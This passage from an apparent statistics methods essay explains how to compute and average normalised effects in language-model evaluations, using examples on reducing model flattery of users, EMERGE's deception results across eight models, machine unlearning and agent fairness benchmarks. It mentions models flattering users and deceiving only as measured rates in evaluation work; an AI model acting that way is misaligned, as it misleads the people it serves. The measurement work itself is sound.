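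Researchers should therefore choose the reference before they measure the intervention, and run it on every model with the same prompts, judge and settings. They should publish its exact wording or code, the number of runs and the rate it produced in each model. If a better reference appears later, they can report a second value next to the original. Publishing the baseline and treated rates as well lets readers who prefer a different maximum calculate N themselves.

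## Small denominators, noise and averaging

Models A, B and C all had a normalised effect of 0.40, but the value for C is much less certain. Suppose the researcher collected 400 responses from each model with the added sentence and 400 without it. Model A avoided flattery in 360 responses at baseline and 216 with the sentence, while model C avoided it in 40 and 24. If five more or five fewer of the treated responses had avoided flattery by chance, N would have changed by about 0.01 for A and 0.13 for C.

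### The error in a single value

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the researcher repeated the experiment. For N, it is easiest to start from the survival ratio, R = (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), since N = 1 − R. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference:

ln R = ln(1 − p1) − ln(1 − p0)

A rate p estimated from n independent responses has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A small error in p changes ln(1 − p) by that error divided by 1 − p, so the variance of ln(1 − p) is p(1 − p)/n divided by (1 − p)², or p/[n(1 − p)]. The variances of two independent estimates add, which gives the standard error of ln R:

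SE ≈ √( p1/[n1(1 − p1)] + p0/[n0(1 − p0)] )

The 95% interval for ln R extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Exponentiating its two ends and subtracting each result from 1 gives the interval for N.

With 400 responses per condition, a rise from 20% to 52% gives R = 0.6 and N = 0.40. The standard error of ln R is √((1.083 + 0.25)/400) = 0.058, so the interval for R runs from 0.54 to 0.67 and the interval for N from 0.33 to 0.46. A rise from 95% to 97% also gives N = 0.40, but the standard error is √((32.3 + 19)/400) = 0.36, and the interval for N runs from −0.21 to 0.70.

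| Change in the rate | Raw effect and 95% interval (points) | N and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 52% | 32 (25.7 to 38.3) | 0.40 (0.33 to 0.46) |
| 10% to 46% (model A) | 36 (30.3 to 41.7) | 0.40 (0.34 to 0.46) |
| 50% to 70% (model B) | 20 (13.4 to 26.6) | 0.40 (0.28 to 0.50) |
| 90% to 94% (model C) | 4 (0.3 to 7.7) | 0.40 (0.02 to 0.63) |
| 95% to 97% | 2 (−0.7 to 4.7) | 0.40 (−0.21 to 0.70) |

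The raw effect is more precise near the ceiling, because rates close to 100% vary less from sample to sample. But dividing by a small headroom magnifies the remaining error. The researcher would need about 15,400 responses per condition to estimate the survival ratio as precisely in the last row as in the first.

(The lower limit of −0.21 uses the one-sided form. It corresponds to a fall from 95% to about 93.9%, which is only −0.01 on the two-sided form.)

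These intervals rely on a normal approximation, which is poor for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against such intervals when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points. Even with a sample of 400, N in the last row depends on just 20 responses that lack the behaviour at baseline and 12 that lack it with the intervention. If the treated rate is 100%, the formula fails because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The researcher can then use a Bayesian method, which draws thousands of plausible values for each rate from a beta distribution, calculates N for each pair, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

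### When the same prompts run in both conditions

The formula above treats the two sets of responses as independent. But researchers usually run the same prompts in both conditions, and a prompt that elicits flattery in one is likely to elicit it in the other, so some of the variation cancels. Kübler et al., in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, recommend comparing two versions of a model on each sample instead of comparing only their totals. This let them confidently attribute even a 0.3% loss of accuracy to real degradation.

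Suppose the rise from 95% to 97% comes from 400 prompts with one response each per condition. With the sentence added, flattery appeared on 8 of the 20 prompts where it had been absent and disappeared on none. Accounting for the pairing narrows the interval for N from (−0.21, 0.70) to (0.14, 0.58). This is a favourable case, since random sampling would normally make flattery disappear on a few prompts too.

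A paired bootstrap accounts for the pairing without a special formula. The researcher randomly draws, with replacement, as many prompts as the original set contains, keeping both results for each prompt together. They recalculate N from this new set, repeat the process thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the values. This is better than the formula when the two conditions share prompts, the model answers each prompt several times, or the outcome is a score instead of a yes or no. It also works when the denominator comes from a reference intervention, provided that the researcher recalculates the denominator for each resample.

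Shih and colleagues used this method for their steering vectors, with 2,000 resamples of 64 prompts. They also checked that the reference effect was positive in every resample, since the ratio would be meaningless otherwise. The intervals for the normalised effects are 0.38 to 0.72 in Qwen and 0.60 to 1.08 in Llama. Normalising had reversed the order of the two models, but the new order could be due to chance, because the interval for the difference is roughly −0.02 to 0.58 if the two effects are treated as independent.

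The bootstrap cannot make up for missing data. If only three of 400 prompts lack the behaviour at baseline, about 5% of resamples will contain none of those three, and N will be undefined in those resamples.

### Choosing models by a noisy baseline

An error in the measured baseline affects N twice, because p0 appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a model's true rates are 95% and 97%, and the researcher measures the treated rate exactly but gets the baseline slightly wrong:

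| Measured baseline | Apparent gain (points) | Apparent headroom (points) | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| 94% | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 95% (correct) | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 96% | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 97% | 0 | 3 | 0 |

At a baseline of 20%, with the same true N, an error of one point would change N by less than 0.01.

A baseline that is too low by chance makes N too high, so noise alone can create a negative correlation between N and the baseline. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* (2026) describes this problem in physics education, where measurement error can make normalised gains appear to depend on students' starting scores even if their rate of learning does not. This may partly explain why Marx and Cummings found a bias in favour of low starters when they calculated gains student by student. Researchers who plot N against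 the baseline for many language models should expect the same artefact, particularly near the ceiling.

The error becomes a systematic bias when researchers use the measured baseline to choose what to study. Suppose many versions of a model all flatter the user 95% of the time, and a researcher tests each version 100 times. To leave headroom, they keep only versions with a measured rate of 93% or less. About a quarter of the versions will pass by chance, with an average measured rate of 92%. If the researcher then adds a sentence that has no effect and tests these versions again, the average rate will be about 95%. The sentence will seem to have raised the rate by 3 of the 8 available points, giving an N of 0.38.

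Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also happens with prompts. If a model flatters the user 10% of the time on every prompt, about 35% of the prompts will show no flattery in ten runs. When those prompts are run again with no intervention, the model will flatter the user about 10% of the time, which looks like an N of 0.10. The solution is again to select the prompts using one batch of runs and measure their baseline on a new batch.

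### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

Researchers often want a single N for several groups of prompts or several models. They can calculate N for each group or model and average the results, or average the rates first and calculate N once. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014), a guide for physics teachers, calls these the average of gains and the gain of averages. Hake's official definition is the gain of averages, but many researchers use the average of gains.

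The average of the ratios and the ratio of the averages can even have opposite signs. Suppose an added sentence raises flattery from 20% to 60% on questions about the user's writing, and lowers it from 98% to 96% on an equal number of questions about the user's plans. The one-sided N is 40/80 = 0.50 for the writing questions and −2/2 = −1 for the planning questions, so the average of the ratios is −0.25. But the average rate rose from 59% to 78%, so the ratio of the averages is 19/41 = +0.46.

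The two-sided form gives the questions about plans an N of −2/98 = −0.02, which brings the average of the two values to +0.24. Another option is to take the geometric mean of the survival ratios, 0.5 and 2, which is 1 and gives an N of zero.

| Method | Combined N |
|---|---|
| Average of the one-sided values | −0.25 |
| Geometric mean of the survival ratios | 0 |
| Average of the two-sided values | +0.24 |
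| Ratio of the averages | +0.46 |

The ratio of the averages weights each group by its headroom. Writing questions had 80 points of headroom and questions about plans had 2, so the questions about plans get about 2% of the weight. In the simple averages they get half, which makes those averages very sensitive to noise. If each group has 100 responses, a change in three of them can raise the treated rate on the questions about plans from 96% to 99%. This raises the average of the one-sided values from −0.25 to +0.50 and the average of the two-sided values from +0.24 to +0.50, but the ratio of the averages only from 0.46 to 0.50. The two-sided form therefore limits the effect of small decreases near the ceiling, but not of small increases.

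In physics teaching, this problem is most severe for individual students. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) points out that a student who starts with a high score and does slightly worse on the second test can have a very large negative normalised gain. Class averages are almost never close to perfect, which is one reason the class-level ratio is widely used.

The ratio of the averages minus the average of N equals the covariance between headroom and N across the groups, divided by the average headroom. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) interprets a higher ratio of the averages as meaning that students with low starting scores had larger gains. But noise in the baseline also makes the difference positive, because a baseline that is too low by chance raises both headroom and N.

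For EMERGE's deception results, the two ways of averaging give similar answers. The eight models' normalised effects average 0.43, and dividing their average effect by their average headroom gives about 0.45. All eight had between 30 and 60 points of headroom, so no model had a tiny denominator.

Computer scientists similarly debate how to average processor speeds across programs. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) advises choosing the mean based on which quantity matters and whether absolute or relative changes in it are important. It also warns that averaging values normalised to different baselines can distort differences and even rankings.

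For a fixed set of prompts, the ratio of the averages is the right choice because it measures the change in the overall rate. If the groups are different models and the aim is to estimate how strongly an intervention affects a typical one, each model should count equally. Averaging the models' individual normalised effects is then better, but it requires many more responses from the models near the ceiling.

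### A model that relearned both faster and slower

In *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, Wu and Lim (2026) found a real case in which the sign of a result depends on whether it is normalised. They study machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. They trained models to sort messages from bank customers into 77 categories, then made them unlearn four. For comparison, they trained other copies without any examples of those four categories.

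One of their experiments tested whether an unlearned model relearns the forgotten categories faster than a retrained copy learns them. They trained both versions for 25 updates on 1, 5 or 20 examples per category, with two random seeds for each number of examples. At several points they measured the average probability each version gave to the correct category on 160 messages it had not trained on. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B with 20 examples per category and one of the seeds.

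| | Unlearned | Retrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.614 | 0.477 | +0.137 |
| Average probability during training | 0.898 | 0.826 | +0.072 |
| Gain over the starting probability | 0.284 | 0.349 | −0.065 |
| Gain as a share of headroom | 0.74 | 0.67 | +0.07 |

The unlearned version's gain was 81% of the retrained version's, but its headroom was only 74% as large, so it covered a larger share of its headroom. The difference in raw gains and the difference in normalised gains have opposite signs whenever the ratio of the two gains lies between the ratio of the headrooms and 1.

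More test messages would not resolve the conflict. The interval for the difference in gains runs from −0.108 to −0.025, and the interval for the difference in shares runs from 0.025 to 0.108, so neither includes zero. The difference in gains was also negative, and the difference in shares positive, in all six combinations of seed and number of examples. It is less clear that the result would hold for other categories, because only four were forgotten. Resampling the categories instead of the messages widens the interval for gains to between −0.165 and 0.053, which includes zero.

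Wu and Lim treat the headroom measure as a secondary check and caution that neither adjustment reveals a model's intrinsic rate of learning. That seems right, because the experiment does not establish that each update closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, which would justify comparing shares, or that each adds a fixed amount, which would justify comparing gains. The result for another model, Apertus-8B, is easier to interpret because its unlearned version started lower than the retrained one, at 0.326 against 0.429, and did better on every measure.

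The headroom measure was a ratio of averages. Averaging a separate ratio for each message would have measured something different and could have given great weight to messages that started with a probability near 1.

The benchmark's main measure divides how far an unlearning method moves a model towards the retrained copy by the original distance between the two. That distance can be very small. On a second dataset, it was 0.298 when the model chose among all 151 options but 0.039 when it chose among 24. An error of 0.01 in the numerator would change the ratio by 0.03 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. Wu and Lim therefore report absolute changes alongside the ratios, and omit the average of the per-category ratios for this dataset.

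They also compute intervals by recalculating each ratio in 5,000 paired resamples but, like EMERGE's, these intervals do not cover the variation between training runs. Training Qwen3.5-9B with a different seed lowered its score on the main measure from 0.54 to 0.14.

### Choosing a measure after seeing the results

The headroom result for Qwen3.5-9B suggests that the unlearned model relearned faster, but the difference in gains suggests the opposite. Wu and Lim report both and treat the disagreement as part of the result. A researcher who picks one measure after seeing the data can badly mislead readers without intending to, because each measure is defensible. In the flattery example with two kinds of question, four defensible averages ranged from −0.25 to +0.46. Deciding which cases to exclude adds further options.

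The measure, like the maximum, is best fixed in advance. Shih and colleagues fixed their models, tasks, prompts and scoring before examining the outcomes. They had picked those tasks and settings because steering worked well there, but they used separate calibration data to make that choice.

When a plan turns out to have a mistake, the researcher should disclose the change and its consequences. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents treat people differently in hiring, lending and medical triage by giving models the same profile under six names that suggest different races and genders. They planned to correct for multiple comparisons across every combination of model, task and condition tested. After seeing that this would count some overlapping data twice, they kept only one result per combination. Four combinations showed a significant effect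 under the revised rule, compared with six under the original wording and three under a stricter correction. They report all three counts so readers can judge how much the change matters.

### Leaving out small denominators

A simple safeguard is to exclude cases in which the denominator is too small. Zheng and Shi (2026) do this in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, which studies contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to repeat words from earlier in its prompt. For example, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", a model becomes more likely to name Tokyo as the capital of China. They measured how much a distracting fact like this lowered the model's preference for the correct answer. They then switched off some of the model's attention heads (components that move information between words) and measured how much of the lost preference returned.

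The normalised recovery is the amount regained divided by the amount lost. Regaining 0.5 therefore gives a recovery of 1 if the distraction caused a loss of 0.5, but 0.25 if it caused a loss of 2. Zheng and Shi kept only cases in which the model preferred the correct answer when there was no distraction, and in which the distraction caused a loss of at least 0.5. This left 1,722 of 2,280 test cases.

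The rule kept 92% of the cases about associations, such as countries and capitals, but only 49% of those about attributes, such as colour and shape. The results for attributes therefore describe only the half of the cases in which the distraction did measurable harm. Zheng and Shi acknowledge that these results cannot show what switching off the heads does when the earlier context is harmless or helpful.

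The threshold also doesn't remove the influence of the denominator among the cases that remain:

| Type of question | Cases kept | Average drop | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 49% | 2.69 | 1.80 |
| Taxonomy | 83% | 3.60 | 1.53 |
| Associations | 92% | 3.92 | 1.50 |
| Parts and wholes | 82% | 4.77 | 1.03 |

Recovery was larger for the types of question where the drop was smaller. Switching off the heads may have raised the preference for the correct answer by a fairly similar amount for every type, and much of the difference in recovery would then come from the denominator, which is the drop. A recovery above 1 means the model ended up with a stronger preference than it had before the distraction.

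Selecting cases with a large drop could also produce regression to the mean, since almost any disturbance might improve an unusually bad result. But switching off random heads had effects near zero or below, which is good evidence against that explanation here. The main comparison, between heads found on related and unrelated types of question, showed the same pattern with thresholds from 0.25 to 1.0.

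In AgentFairBench, small denominators come from models that answer too consistently. The benchmark divides the spread of a model's scores across the six names by the spread expected from the model's random variation alone. Llama 3.1 8B, run at temperature zero, gave almost identical answers every time in some tests. Dividing by nearly zero produced large and very uncertain ratios in six combinations of task and condition. Morla and colleagues marked these as degenerate and relied on a test that needs no division, which shuffles the names within each profile many times and checks whether the real differences between groups are larger than the differences after shuffling.

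Their earlier drafts got the denominator wrong in two other ways. One draft divided the range of six scores by the difference between two runs. If the noise is normally distributed, the range of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, even with no bias, so the draft's ratio of 2.4 was almost entirely an artefact. Another draft resampled the data for the numerator but simulated the denominator separately. Together with two other errors, this made the intervals about three times too wide.

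Excluding individual test items at the floor or ceiling raises a further problem, because there are so many of them. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a test of 2,492 questions about a Chinese system of fortune-telling, all six models got the same 45% of questions right and the same 8% wrong. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared older and newer versions of two small models on 2,000 questions, with ten answers per question from each version. It excluded questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, which removed 52% of the questions for the Llama pair and 67% for the Qwen pair.

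For the Qwen pair, 560 questions changed by more than the estimated noise. That is 28% of the full test but 86% of the questions left after the exclusion. Cacioli reports both percentages, which is important because they give very different impressions of how much the new version changed.

The exclusion also selects for questions on which accuracy changed. The older Qwen model consistently got 953 questions wrong and 763 right. The rule removed 1,348 of these and kept 368, which make up more than half of the 652 questions in the analysis. These 368 stayed in only because the newer model's accuracy on them was different, so all those that started at 0% had improved and all those that started at 100% had got worse.

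A similar pattern appears for the Llama pair. Among questions that the older version answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 improved reliably and none got worse. Among those it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes this pattern to regression towards the middle, but argues that regression is not the full explanation, because the newer Llama lost ground in physics and the newer Qwen in law. Regression alone would not concentrate the losses in different subjects for the two families.

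Exclusions can also favour the intervention under study. In *Introduction of interactive learning into French university physics classrooms* (2013), one analysis left out many students whose scores had stayed the same or fallen, which probably exaggerated the measured effect, according to the paper. Researchers comparing language models can avoid most of these problems by applying the threshold to a separate batch of baseline runs before they see any treated results. They can still report the raw effect and its interval for every excluded model, because neither requires a denominator.
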